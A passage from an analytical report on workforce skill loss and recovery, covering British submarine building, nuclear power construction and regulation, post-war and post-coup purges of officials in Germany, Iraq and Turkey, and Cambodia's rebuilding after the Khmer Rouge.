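This comparison somewhat understates the yard's work, because it has also been building the Dreadnought class, and none of those boats is finished yet. The pace also depends on how quickly the ministry orders submarines. Still, the yard would have to more than double its recent rate of completion, and MPs have heard doubts about whether it can.

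Costs have risen too. In 2011 the ministry expected all seven Astutes to cost about £9 billion, but by 2026 the total had passed £12 billion. Scott attributes the industry's difficulties partly to lost skills and to specialist suppliers that became fragile or left when orders fell. RAND found in 2005 that the yard could replace the suppliers it was losing. Both can be true, because finding and approving a new supplier takes time.

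Some evidence suggests that the yard is getting faster. The UK government's *Major £8.4bn investment advances UK nuclear deterrent and backs British industry* reports that productivity at Barrow rose by 40 per cent in three years. But this is the customer's own figure, in a press release announcing new funding, and the release does not give the method or the starting point. If productivity was very low to begin with, the yard could still be slow.

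About 47,000 people work in Britain's defence nuclear industry, including its suppliers, and the government forecasts demand for about 65,000 by 2030. If the industry meets that forecast, more than a quarter of its workers in 2030 will have joined since 2026, even if nobody leaves. In *Burnham drives defence to deliver security and growth in every postcode* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises 22,000 apprenticeships by 2035. Many of these recruits will need experienced colleagues to teach them while the yard is trying to build faster.

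The yard will also compete for staff with the bases that maintain submarines. The Ministry of Defence expects a new maintenance contract to create 3,000 jobs, mainly in Plymouth, Bristol and on the Clyde, according to its *Major £8 billion investment to upgrade UK nuclear submarine availability*. RAND thought Barrow's remoteness made it harder to attract designers and engineers. In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee called for more investment in the town because the submarine programme depends on attracting and keeping skilled staff there, according to its press release on Wired-Gov. A planned upgrade of the shipyard has been delayed, but the government told Breaking Defense that the yard would still produce a submarine every 18 months.

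Australia has never built a nuclear submarine and will need British help with SSN-AUKUS, so some of Barrow's experts may soon be teaching Australians. Hill (2026), in *AUKUS may slim down British SSN workforce in the coming years*, warns that helping Australia could draw on the specialists Britain needs for its own fleet of up to 12 boats.

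## Engineers, welders and regulators for nuclear power stations

The Barrow yard lost its skills because it had no submarines to build. Companies that build nuclear power stations had a similar gap in work when orders largely stopped in the United States and Europe. University nuclear engineering programmes also shrank, because fewer students wanted to enter an industry that was not building anything.

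### Nuclear engineering degrees

The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) and its predecessors have surveyed American nuclear engineering programmes since 1972. The table takes its peaks and lows from ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data 50-Year Trend Assessment, 1966-2015* (2017) and its 2013 figures from the American Nuclear Society's *Where Do Nuclear Engineering Students Work After Graduation?*

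| Degree | Early peak | Low | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | almost 865 (1978) | 120 (2001) | 655 |
| Master's | over 550 (1977) | 130 (2002) | 362 |
| Doctorate | over 180 (1970) | about 65 (2002) | 147 |

The number of bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering fell by 86 per cent over 23 years. Twelve years after the low, it was back to three-quarters of the peak, but the recovery did not last. According to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*, only 454 students took a bachelor's degree in 2022, 25 per cent fewer than in 2012. The number of doctorates rose, and the 2022 total was the highest since 1966 (ORISE, 2024).

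Most of the US nuclear engineering programmes that closed never reopened. The country had 77 programmes in 1975, 38 in 2000 and 35 in 2015, and by the 2022 survey the universities of Cincinnati and Maine had closed theirs or were closing them. Enrolment fell from nearly 3,900 students in 1975 to about 1,215 in 2000, but recovered to more than 3,450 in 2015, when the average programme had about twice as many students as 40 years earlier. The surviving departments had enough teachers and equipment to grow, perhaps partly because the number of new PhDs, from whom teachers are recruited, had fallen less than the number of bachelor's degrees.

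Degree counts also overstate the supply of engineers to power stations. The number of new graduates planning to work in industry fell from 366 in 1975 to 189 in 2015. Others went into fields such as nuclear medicine.

Three universities that are now expanding their teaching show how much depends on what they kept:

- Kansas State dropped its nuclear engineering major in 1996 but kept its graduate programmes and its reactor, one of 25 university research reactors in the country. It relaunched the major in 2025 without much difficulty, according to KMUW's *A Kansas nuclear engineering program is back* (2026), and more than 50 students joined. Most were already at the university, so the first intake may flatter the demand.
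- The University of Utah had kept a nuclear programme, but it taught mainly medical physics and isotopes. It plans seven new classes, including one on power plants, for autumn 2027. KPCW's *New courses are in the works at University of Utah* (2026) reports that enrolment in an introductory class has risen from between 20 and 25 to almost 50.
- Arizona State has thousands of engineering graduates a year but no nuclear engineering programme. It is borrowing expertise from Purdue and the University of Tennessee, and its students will use Purdue's reactor remotely, according to KJZZ's *ASU aims to meet growing gap in U.S. nuclear energy workforce* (2026). They will earn short certificates instead of degrees.

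The government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity in 25 years. Penn State's *$2M DOE grant to fund development of nuclear industry readiness program* cites a projection that the country's reactor workforce will grow from about 100,000 to 375,000 by 2050, or more than 11,000 people a year. Most of the added workers will presumably be technicians, tradespeople and other kinds of engineers, so the 454 graduates of 2022 are not the only source of recruits. The Department of Energy has awarded $49 million to ten university-led training projects.

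### Flamanville 3

France lost much of its ability to build reactors during its own gap in construction, even though it kept a large fleet running. Between 1984 and 1991, the state-owned utility, EDF, began its last four reactors before the gap. It had more generating capacity than it needed, so it did not start another until December 2007, when it poured the first concrete for Flamanville 3 in Normandy. Flamanville 3 is an EPR, a large Franco-German design.

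In 2019, after another delay to the Flamanville reactor, EDF's chairman asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what had gone wrong. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019) drew on EDF's internal documents and about 70 interviews. EDF had wanted a new reactor in the early 2000s partly to preserve the industry's skills. By then many specialists had retired, and others had not used their construction skills for years. Maintaining the existing reactors had not preserved those skills.

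| Date of estimate | Construction cost | Expected milestone |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | €3.3bn (2005 prices) | In service in June 2012 |
| July 2011 | €6.0bn (2011 prices) | Connected to the grid in 2016 |
| September 2015 | €10.5bn (2015 prices) | Fuel loaded in late 2018 |
| October 2019 | €12.4bn (2015 prices) | Fuel loaded at the end of 2022 |

EDF missed the last of these dates too. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, 17 years after the first concrete.

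The original plan for Flamanville allowed 54 months for construction, which Folz called unrealistic at best. EDF had taken 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading at Chooz B1, the first reactor of its previous series. At that pace, it would have loaded Flamanville's fuel in October 2019, the month Folz published his report. Chooz may be too lenient a standard, since EDF was in no hurry for the electricity. But Paluel 1, the first reactor of an earlier series, took 100 months even though EDF needed the power. Much of the apparent delay at Flamanville therefore came from a schedule that EDF had never come close to meeting.

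### The welding faults

Folz found that EDF, its suppliers and the bodies that inspected their work had lost skills. EDF's design offices had lost touch with industrial practice and sometimes issued specifications that nobody could meet, such as the first flatness requirements for the reactor's base slab. At Framatome, which made the reactor's main components, a long period with too little work had badly damaged know-how at the Chalon-Saint-Marcel factory.

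He singled out welding, where some firms lacked the skill and the industry as a whole was short of qualified welders. The faults began early and continued for a decade:

- In 2008 and 2009, poor welds on pipes passing through the steel lining of the reactor building contributed to a delay of about 11 months. Another contractor had to repair them.
- In November 2010 the manufacturer found defects in 80 per cent of the welds that attached fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel. Repairs lasted until 2015.
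- In 2012 EDF discovered many faults in the welds on the brackets of the main crane, although inspectors had passed them. A new firm had to design and make replacements, which took more than a year.
- In 2014 trouble with the welds between the steam generators and the main cooling pipes stopped work for several months.

The most damaging case involved the pipes that carry steam out of the reactor building. EDF's safety case assumed these pipes could not break, so their welds had to meet an especially high standard. Welders worked on the pipes between 2013 and 2016, but EDF did not announce until early 2017 that the welds fell short. It agreed to repair about 50. Another eight, where the pipes pass through the walls of the building, were much harder to reach. EDF first tried to show these eight welds were good enough, then proposed to repair them after the reactor had started. The safety authority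 rejected both ideas, and in June 2019 it required EDF to repair them before start-up.

*Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, a report by the French parliament's science and technology office (OPECST), attributed the faulty welds at the Flamanville reactor partly to a loss of industrial skills. But a shortage of good welders does not fully explain why a fault could go unreported for so long. Folz thought that inspectors were overwhelmed by paperwork and had lost sight of the manual work they were supposed to watch.

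### How much of the overrun was due to lost skills

EDF divided the overrun among four causes, which did not include lost skills. It used an estimate of about €10.5 billion that it held until July 2018. The last column combines EDF's two sets of percentages, weighted by the size of each overrun. It is approximate because the underlying figures use different price years.

| Cause | Contracts (about €5.6bn over) | Design and engineering (about €1.7bn over) | Combined |
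|---|---|---|---|
| More materials and work than planned | 35% | 27% | 33% |
| Regulation | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| Mishaps and the cost of building the first of a kind | 38% | 9% | 31% |

Faulty welding would appear mainly under mishaps and delay, which together make up about 53 per cent. Lost skills cannot have caused all of that, because both categories also include problems such as a fatal accident that stopped work at the site for two months. But an engineering office with more recent experience might have estimated the quantities of concrete and pipe better, so lost skills may also explain part of the first row. Folz called EDF's breakdown imprecise and sometimes arbitrary.

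Unfinished design was a large problem in its own right. Managers believed that 40 per cent of the engineering would be complete at first concrete, leaving three million hours of work. The total eventually passed 20 million, and EDF made about 4,500 design changes. Management was also weak, as EDF did not appoint a full-time project director until 2015. France introduced new rules for nuclear pressure equipment in December 2005, but the authorities and manufacturers spent years working out what the rules meant while factories were already making the parts.

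China built two EPRs, the same design as Flamanville's, at Taishan, with a workforce that had been building nuclear power stations steadily for about 20 years. It loaded fuel into the first reactor after 102 months, when EDF expected to need about 180 at Flamanville. The Chinese project still took more than twice as long as planned and cost about 60 per cent more than its budget, so even a well-practised workforce found the EPR very hard to build.

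The difference of six and a half years is too large to blame on skills alone. Taishan started almost two years later and could learn from the French site and from another EPR in Finland. It also had more space, and its managers and many of its engineers worked on site from the beginning. Folz considered their presence more important than the site's other advantages.

### Whether a second reactor goes faster

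If lost skills slow down a first reactor, the same workers should do better on the next one. At Taishan, the second reactor took 113 months to enter service, compared with 110 for the first. Workers had borrowed parts from the second reactor whenever the first needed replacements. The second reactor made up some time during start-up, going from fuel loading to full service in about five months, compared with eight for the first.

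Builders poured the first concrete for unit 3 of the Vogtle station in Georgia in March 2013 and for unit 4 that November. The units entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. Each took a little under ten and a half years, so the second was no faster to build. Unit 4 may still have needed less labour, since construction time also depends on how many people managers assign to a reactor.

A longer interval between reactors may give builders more chance to use what they have learned. EDF began Civaux 2, the last reactor of its previous series, seven years after Chooz B1. It loaded the fuel 98 months after construction began, compared with 142 months at Chooz B1. This improvement was much larger than any at Taishan or Vogtle, though some of it may have come from a more urgent schedule.

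### Training French welders again

The finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, released Folz's findings in October 2019 and gave EDF a month to plan how to deal with problems such as the skills shortage, according to World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*. EDF responded with a programme called Excell to improve skills and quality. It also founded a welding school with the nuclear fuel maker Orano and two shipbuilders. The school opened in 2022 near Cherbourg, a short drive from Flamanville.

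Flamanville's start-up in 2024 is weak evidence that this training worked, because welders had done most of their work on the reactor before the school opened. A fairer test would be the share of welds on the next French reactors that pass inspection the first time.

Folz also wanted a stable, long-term programme of new reactors, much as RAND had recommended regular submarine orders for Barrow. Some of Flamanville's contractors had been reluctant to recruit or invest because they saw no prospect of further contracts, a problem that a welding school alone cannot solve.

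### Staffing the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, expects many more applications for new designs but has been losing the people who would review them. In the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), officials told the commissioners that 510 permanent employees had left between January 2025 and 19 April 2026, while 59 had joined. Those who left made up nearly a fifth of the workforce, judging by the NRC's June 2025 projection that 291 departures that fiscal year would amount to 10.8 per cent.

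About two-thirds of those who left had retired, and 112 had taken the government's paid resignation offer. They included many senior leaders, some of whom went to work for the industry they had regulated. The agency gave supervisors "knowledge management toolkits" to collect what departing staff knew.

A hiring freeze kept the NRC from replacing most of these people until January 2026. The agency has since cut the average time to hire an outside candidate to 53 days, and by late April another 56 people were about to start or return.

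New graduates join the NRC through an 18-month programme, with three months of classes followed by three five-month apprenticeships in different parts of the agency. The groups that began in 2020, 2022 and 2024 produced 23, 25 and 23 graduates. The NRC planned to take 30 people in July 2026 and now intends to recruit every year. At 30 a year, replacing 510 people through this programme alone would take 17 years, so the agency will also have to hire experienced people, in competition with the companies it regulates.

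Eighteen months is also only the time it takes to reach a first permanent post. Inspectors and licence reviewers need technical qualifications for their particular work, and the NRC has more than 80 qualification programmes. Until recently it could not tell, across the agency, which staff had completed which programmes. It has now put the records in one place, which should at least let it count how many staff are proficient as well as how many it employs.

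Congress gave the NRC new powers in 2024 to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that in two years the agency had used only the bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 employees. NRC officials had said in May that they were advertising some posts for direct hire, but they may not have filled any of them by July, or may have used a different legal authority. Officials told GAO that before using the other powers they needed to finish a reorganisation and a tool for forecasting staffing needs. The NRC has delayed the tool several times and now expects it by the end of 2026.

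The White House has proposed cutting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by another 196 posts, or 7 per cent, in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop. Commissioner Matthew Marzano said in May that the agency's workforce was already at its lowest level in well over a decade and that its workload had never been higher. He called the trend "untenable" if the NRC was to license reactors on time and oversee them properly.

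## Civil services after political purges: Germany, Iraq and Turkey

A political purge leaves a reserve of trained people whom the state has declared unfit to serve, whereas most of those who left the US nuclear regulator had retired or taken another job. In Germany after 1945 and Iraq after 2003, occupying powers removed officials because they had belonged to the ruling party. In Turkey after 2016, the government removed people it linked to an attempted coup. West Germany eventually gave nearly all its dismissed officials a right to return, Iraq partly reversed its purge, and Turkey reinstated about one in seven of those who appealed.

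### Screening officials in the American zone

The four powers that occupied Germany agreed to remove every official who had been more than a nominal member of the Nazi party, a policy called denazification. The American zone covered Bavaria, Hesse, Württemberg-Baden and, from 1947, Bremen. The American military government made officials and applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their past. From July 1945 it counted people who had joined the party before 1 May 1937 as active Nazis and required their dismissal.

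*Denazification (Cumulative Review)* (1948), a report by the US military government in Germany (OMGUS), counts about 1.5 million completed investigations by the end of May 1946 and some 308,000 people removed or excluded. The second figure includes job applicants and people in important private posts, so it is not a count of lost officials. Figures for individual services give a better idea of those losses. The Americans removed one in three of the people they screened in German finance, and dismissed or demoted about 20,000 (27.5 per cent) of the 73,000 postal workers they investigated. Austria, which had its own denazification, dismissed 100,000 state officials, about a third of the total, according to DÖW, a Viennese archive on resistance and persecution.

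OMGUS reported that the finance offices had kept up their essential functions despite the removals. The claim is plausible for routine work, though OMGUS was judging its own policy. The courts had far more trouble keeping up their work.

At least 80 per cent of German judges, prosecutors and court administrators had joined the Nazi Party by 1945, according to Szanajda's *Restoring Administrations of Justice in Early Practice* (2014). The Allied armies closed the courts as they advanced. American military courts then tried criminal cases, partly under German law, while civil cases waited for German courts to reopen. In one part of Hesse, the Americans examined 150 questionnaires from lawyers and judges and found only 25 people eligible for an interview.

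Hesse employed 583 judges and prosecutors before 1945. By February 1946 it had appointed 235, and its justice minister said he urgently needed another 220. When the state's highest appeal court opened that May, Hesse had 286 of the 569 judges and prosecutors that the American plan required.

By early 1946, less than a year after the surrender, most German courts in the zone had reopened, but with only about 40 per cent of their 1938 personnel. The number of criminal cases had also risen sharply. The justice ministers filled some of the gaps with elderly judges, people who had not practised for years because of the war, and refugee lawyers from the Sudetenland. They also tried to recruit judges who had fled the Nazis and wanted to return.

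The purge caused only part of the shortage, as many lawyers had died in the war or were still in prison camps. The dismissed judges were the only large group of qualified people available. Their knowledge was still useful because the Allies had repealed the most flagrant Nazi laws and told judges to apply the rest by the standards of the Weimar Republic, under which many of them had trained.

### How the dismissed officials came back

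In June 1946 the Americans handed denazification to the German state governments. A new law required every adult in their zone to register, and it barred anyone with a case to answer from any work except ordinary labour until a tribunal had cleared them. Minor Nazi Party members therefore pressed for early hearings. People with more to hide did not, and the tribunals left their cases until later.

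The table shows the German authorities' findings, by March 1947, on 42,942 people whom American screeners had classed as unemployable. The figures come from OMGUS.

| German finding | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major offender or offender | 1,409 | 3% |
| Lesser offender | 6,697 | 16% |
| Follower | 26,837 | 62% |
| Exonerated | 1,704 | 4% |
| Proceedings dropped | 4,253 | 10% |
| No case to answer | 2,042 | 5% |

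The tribunals classed about four-fifths as followers or better. Followers usually paid a fine and could then return to work. The German historian Lutz Niethammer later called the tribunals "follower factories". The table probably overstates their leniency somewhat, because many of the worst cases had not yet been heard. The two procedures also used different criteria, since the Americans had gone by a person's rank and date of joining, while the tribunals heard evidence about conduct.

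Pressure to finish the trials grew. At their early 1947 pace, the tribunals would have needed more than eight years to try the remaining cases. In October 1947 the military government let followers resume most kinds of work before their hearings, and in March 1948 it lifted most of the remaining restrictions on people awaiting trial.

The last step was a federal law of 11 May 1951. It gave dismissed officials a claim to reinstatement unless a tribunal had ruled them unfit for public service or they had worked for the Gestapo, the secret police. It also covered officials who had lost their posts because Germany no longer held the territory where they worked. The Insider, a news outlet, attributes the law to a shortage of qualified staff, public pressure and the growing conflict with the Soviet Union.

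The law mostly confirmed judges who were already in office. Szanajda reports that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 15,000 judges and prosecutors in office in 1950 were former Nazis. Without them, West Germany would have had at most 5,000 judges and prosecutors.

West Germany restored most of its judiciary in less time than it took to train a new judge. A German judge needed a law degree and about three years of practical training, six to seven years in all, so a student who started in autumn 1945 would have qualified in 1951 or later. The FAA, by contrast, took four or five times as long as a controller's training to restore its number of air traffic controllers, largely without the people it had fired.

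In what became East Germany, the Soviet authorities dismissed most of the judges and replaced many of them with "people's judges", who at first took courses of only six months. This kept former Nazis off the bench, but the new judges had little legal training and owed their careers to the new rulers.

### What West Germany paid for its quick recovery

The federal ministries employed former Nazi party members for decades. Of the justice ministry's 170 leading jurists between 1949 and 1973, 90 had belonged to the party and 34 to its paramilitary force, the SA, according to DW's *Germany's justice ministry and its Nazi past* (2016), which covers an official inquiry. The share of former party members did not fall in the early years. The Local's *Most of post-war justice ministry were Nazis* (2016) reports that they made up 77 per cent of the ministry's senior officials in 1957, twelve years after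 the war.

The West German interior ministry was similar. Compass-Infodienst, a German information service, reports that 54 per cent of its senior staff had belonged to the Nazi party or an affiliated organisation, against about 14 per cent in the East German ministry. Historians at ZZF Potsdam found that few of the West German officials had come from the Reich interior ministry. The new ministry had recruited experienced officials from elsewhere, so it inherited their general skills and political past but little of the old ministry's expertise.

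Party membership is a crude measure of political outlook. Some people joined out of conviction and others to keep their jobs, and Nazi laws and regulations put heavy pressure on the legal profession to join. The Americans' questionnaires could not show how a judge had behaved in political trials, which mattered far more than when the judge had joined the party.

The officials' conduct after the war is better evidence. In 1968 parliament passed a technical law, drafted in the justice ministry, that unexpectedly shortened the limitation period for many accomplices to Nazi murders and ended a number of prosecutions. Eduard Dreher, who headed the section responsible, had been a prosecutor at a Nazi special court. Nobody has proved that he intended the result, but a ministry with fewer officials of his background might have checked more carefully for it.

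Judges also protected one another. Szanajda writes that no member of the Nazi special courts was held accountable in West Germany for the sentences they had passed. In the early 1960s, parliament offered compromised judges and prosecutors early retirement. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Bonn Announces Figures of Nazi Judges Still Active in Courts* gives a government count of 157 such officials, all but 14 of whom accepted. Those who accepted had served for more than a decade by then and left with their pensions.

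Szanajda nevertheless considers the rebuilding of the justice system a success. He argues that appeal courts, lay jurors and new constitutional courts kept compromised judges from abusing their office, and that the American zone produced no objectionable rulings. The most notorious post-war verdict came from the French zone, where a court refused in 1946 to punish a man who had taken part in the murder of former finance minister Matthias Erzberger. A higher authority overturned the verdict.

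His argument is stronger for ordinary cases than for the treatment of Nazi crimes. An appeal court can correct a bad judgment, but not a failure to prosecute or a law that a ministry has drafted badly. American inspectors spot-checked cases that prosecutors had dropped and usually found nothing wrong, but they had too few trained people to check many. Szanajda also records that the reopened courts passed strikingly mild sentences. Contemporaries explained this as a reaction to the severity of Nazi justice, so it is not clear evidence of sympathy with the defendants.

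The readmission was hardest to defend to the people the Nazis had removed. JTA's *Nazi Victims Seek Action on Their Right to Re-employment* quotes a victims' group that counted 8,000 such officials in Berlin alone. Thousands had returned to office, but thousands more were still unemployed more than eight years later, and the group said authorities treated court orders to re-employ them as mere recommendations. Former Nazis fared better. JTA's *German Court Rules on Reinstatement of Dismissed Nazi Officials* reports that the country's highest court ruled that officials dismissed by the British and Americans had only been suspended and were therefore entitled to seniority and pension rights for the years they had missed.

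### Iraq after 2003

In May 2003, the American-led authority that governed Iraq after the invasion began its purge of Saddam Hussein's Baath party. According to the Middle East Institute, the purge order had two main rules. It dismissed people in the party's top four ranks and banned them from state employment for life. The ban also covered full party members of any rank who worked in the top three levels of management of any government institution.

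The second rule caused the greatest loss of skill because it selected people by the seniority of their jobs. A hospital director or chief engineer could lose his job for holding a minor party rank that a clerk could safely hold.

Estimates of how many people lost their jobs differ widely. Paul Bremer, who signed the order as head of the authority, later wrote that he had expected it to affect about 20,000 people. Common estimates of the actual number reach about 100,000, including tens of thousands of schoolteachers, many of whom had joined the party to get or keep a job. *A Bitter Legacy*, Sissons and Al-Saiedi's detailed study of the purge for the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ), drew on unusual access to the commission that ran it, but the conflict still left many gaps in the evidence.

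Deputies and junior staff took over much of the work, alongside returning exiles, appointees of the new parties and foreign advisers. Some services restarted quickly, and most of Iraq's courtrooms were hearing cases within six months of the war. But ICTJ's *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (2013) says that the purge led to the collapse of many state functions.

Nobody knows how much of that collapse the purge alone caused. Looters had stripped most of the ministries in Baghdad before the order took effect, and most ministries that lost their managers in 2003 had also lost their records, furniture and security. The occupation authority dissolved the army a week after the order, and the violence that followed drove many doctors, engineers and academics abroad.

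Exemptions existed from the start but were decided case by case. In September 2003 the authority passed control of these decisions to an Iraqi commission led by opponents of the old regime, who had little interest in granting exemptions. In April 2004 Bremer accepted that complaints about uneven and unjust treatment were legitimate and promised to speed up the return of teachers.

A 2008 law went further, letting many people in the lowest of the four banned ranks return, except to sensitive bodies such as the courts and security ministries, and giving pensions to most of those above them. By then they had been away for almost five years. The law also kept the vetting commission under a new name. In early 2010 the commission barred about 500 candidates from a parliamentary election, which suggests that it was by then being used against political rivals.

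The Middle East Institute concludes that Iraq's purge eroded the rule of law and intensified sectarian tensions. ICTJ (2013) recommends that other countries vet officials individually instead of purging them. But the German tribunals examined individuals and eventually cleared almost everyone. The advice works only if a country has enough investigators and is willing to act on what they find.

### Turkey after 2016

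On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States who had once been its ally. Within a day the council that supervises the courts suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, nearly a fifth of the total. It eventually dismissed about 4,000.

In Turkey, emergency decrees removed roughly 125,000 other public employees. The decrees listed people by name, gave no individual reasons and banned them from public service for life. About 33,000 were schoolteachers, less than 5 per cent of the country's teachers. Hundreds of thousands of qualified graduates were waiting for teaching posts, so the state could fill the vacancies without a long training programme.

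Judges were harder to replace. Turkey hired new ones quickly, many of them straight from law school or after a few years of private practice. By 2020 it had about 21,000 judges and prosecutors, 40 per cent more than the roughly 15,000 it had before the 2016 coup attempt, but it had taken back very few of those it had dismissed.

Turkey's judiciary grew but lost much of its experience. Reuters calculated in 2020 that at least 45 per cent of the country's judges and prosecutors had three years of experience or less. This is consistent with the number of recruits needed. The state needed about 4,000 people to replace those it had dismissed and another 6,000 to expand, and these 10,000 would make up a little under half of the new total. Many courts must have had few senior judges for the newcomers to learn from.

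Average case times are a poor measure of how losing experienced judges affected Turkey's courts. The purge also brought huge numbers of terrorism cases and dismissal appeals into the courts. Turkey also opened a new tier of regional appeal courts five days after the coup attempt, which changed how long cases took regardless of the judges' experience.

The evidence on the quality of judgments is clearer. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a dismissed teacher whom Turkish courts had convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation largely because he had used a messaging app called ByLock. The court found that Turkish judges had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt. It called the problem systemic and had about 8,500 similar applications pending.

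Inexperience cannot be the main explanation, because Turkey's most senior courts had upheld the conviction. The dismissals probably mattered because every judge who decided such a case had seen thousands of colleagues lose their jobs over suspected links to the same movement, and an acquittal might have looked like sympathy for it. A purge can thus damage the work of people who keep their posts, and hiring more judges does not repair that damage.

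Few of those dismissed returned. A government commission set up in 2017 received about 127,000 applications and accepted 17,960, or 14 per cent. The emergency decrees reinstated several thousand more people. The commission had decided all the applications by January 2023, so someone dismissed in 2016 could have waited more than six years for an answer.

### Departments that lost scholars and departments that lost buildings

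All three countries had been through a war, an invasion or a coup attempt, so it is hard to isolate the effect of removing people. The best causal estimate comes from an earlier German purge. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and politically unwanted officials from the civil service, including the universities. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used those dismissals to measure how losing staff affected science departments.

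Waldinger compared the dismissals with the later Allied bombing, which destroyed the buildings of some German and Austrian science departments and spared others. Neither the dismissed scholars nor the bombed departments had been chosen for the quality of their research, so departments that escaped could serve as a comparison for those that were hit. He measured output mainly by publications in leading journals and followed the departments until 1980.

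When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments typically differ), compared with 0.05 when it lost 10 per cent of its buildings. Bombed departments had recovered by the early 1960s, but those that had lost scholars were still behind in 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals.

The loss of the most distinguished scientists did particular harm because they had attracted other good researchers. A department could fill a vacant chair in a year or two, but the new professor might be weaker and attract weaker colleagues.

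These results do not transfer directly to a tax office or a county court. Most trained people can do much routine work to an acceptable standard, whereas research output depends heavily on a few exceptional people. Laboratories in the 1930s also needed less expensive equipment than they do now, so buildings may matter more today. The study is most relevant to an institution's hardest work, which can suffer long after headcount has recovered. It also measures the damage from a purge that nobody reversed in time, since most of the expelled scholars had emigrated and few came back.

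### Skill, loyalty and legitimacy

There are strong practical reasons to readmit dismissed officials. They keep most of their skills for years, and the fired American air traffic controllers requalified in months. Readmitting them also means the remaining staff don't have to train a whole new cohort at once. Many people on a purge list did nothing worse than join a party that controlled their profession. Leaving them without work or pensions gives them a reason to oppose the new state, as the American authorities in Iraq discovered.

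But readmission rewards people who served a dictatorship and can shut out those who refused. It may also leave a network of old colleagues in charge of appointments. In 1957, former Nazis made up a larger share of senior staff at West Germany's justice ministry than one would expect if its staff were gradually being replaced. Citizens who suffered under the old officials may never trust them, however well they behave.

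Much of the disagreement comes from treating the loss of skill, loyalty and legitimacy as a single loss. Skill is the ability to do the job, and it leaves with the person. Loyalty is the willingness to do the job for the new government and under its laws. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that the person should hold the office. A German judge in 1946 might have been highly skilled and loyal enough to apply the new laws in a property dispute, but a camp survivor who appeared before him might not have accepted that he should be a judge.

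Skill, loyalty and legitimacy do not matter equally in every job. A postal manager needs skill, some loyalty and very little legitimacy, while a judge or police chief needs all three. Readmitting purged officials should therefore be easier to justify in the postal service than in the courts. In West Germany, however, judges were among the hardest officials to replace, even though the courts had the greatest need for people with clean records.

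American-occupied Germany and Iraq both eventually tried to distinguish sensitive posts from others. The Americans kept Nazi followers who had not yet had a hearing out of certain key positions, and Iraq's 2008 law reserved its strictest bans for sensitive institutions. Neither rule had much effect on who could be trusted, because each came after years of damage from blanket exclusions.

A rule based on party rank is quick to apply, but it removes many harmless people with useful skills. Judging each person by their conduct is fairer, but the German tribunals could not do it quickly for millions of people, and the Turkish commission took six years to process 127,000 applications. While cases are pending, the institution either works without its trained staff or employs people it has not yet cleared.

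One way around this is to let officials work under supervision while their cases are pending. The American military government could dismiss any German judge and overturn any judgment, although it seldom intervened in judgments. This let it use the judges' skills before it fully trusted them. But supervisors had to know German law well enough to recognise a bad decision, and the Americans were also short of people who did.

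## Cambodia after 1979: a state with almost no trained staff left

Most of Cambodia's trained people had died or fled, so the country had no large group of dismissed officials to rehire. The Khmer Rouge, a radical communist movement, ruled the country from April 1975 to January 1979. They emptied the cities, closed the schools and courts, and treated educated people as enemies. Between one and two million people died from execution, hunger or disease. The Vietnamese army then drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital, Phnom Penh, set up a new government and stayed for ten years.

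### How many survived and stayed

| Group | Before 1975 | Left in early 1979 | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 450 to 500 | 45 to 57 | 9 to 11% |
| Judges, lawyers and other legal professionals | 400 to 600 | 6 to 12 | 1 to 3% |
| Teachers, professors and education administrators | No total given | No total given | About 25% |

Country Studies' *Health and Welfare* gives the usual count for doctors, 45 remaining out of more than 500. The Cambodia Daily's *Diplomats Recall Cambodia After the Khmer Rouge* gives about 48 out of 450, and Time's *Deathwatch* gives 57 out of 500. According to Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, 20 of the 45 then left the country, which would leave about 25, or 5 per cent of the old number.

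These counts agree closely, but later writers probably copied many of them from the same few sources. *Is enhancing the professionalism of healthcare providers critical to tackling antimicrobial resistance* repeats the usual figures for doctors, dentists and pharmacists but gives 128 surviving medical students instead of 728, which looks like a copying error. Some of the missing doctors had escaped abroad, so the Khmer Rouge did not kill all of them.

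The legal figures come from *They Killed All the Lawyers* (Neilson 1996) and cover people who were alive and still in Cambodia. The estimate for teachers, from *Education Under Occupation* (Clayton 1999), is weaker. Clayton took it partly from Cambodia's education ministry. In an earlier article, *Building the New Cambodia* (1998), he noted that the government installed in 1979 was extremely hostile to the Khmer Rouge, and that two other scholars thought the destruction had varied widely by region and period. None of these sources gives a count of general administrators, though Neilson writes that the new government had no qualified people to run its institutions.

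### Finishing the training of medical students

The medical faculty reopened in December 1979 with almost no Cambodian instructors, but 728 students returned. Clayton, who interviewed more than 50 Cambodians, most of whom had worked in education, reports that the faculty first completed the training of students who had enrolled before 1975. From 1980 to 1983, between 10 and 20 doctors from Vietnam's health ministry helped the few surviving Cambodian doctors teach them. By 1983 the faculty had enough Cambodian doctors to manage without the Vietnamese. It set up a six-year course when new students began in the mid-1980s.

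The half-trained students were therefore Cambodia's most useful source of new staff, because they could qualify sooner than beginners and some could then teach. By 1990 the country had produced 977 doctors, dentists and pharmacists. Few students on the new six-year course could have finished by then, so many of the 977 had probably started their studies before the Khmer Rouge took power.

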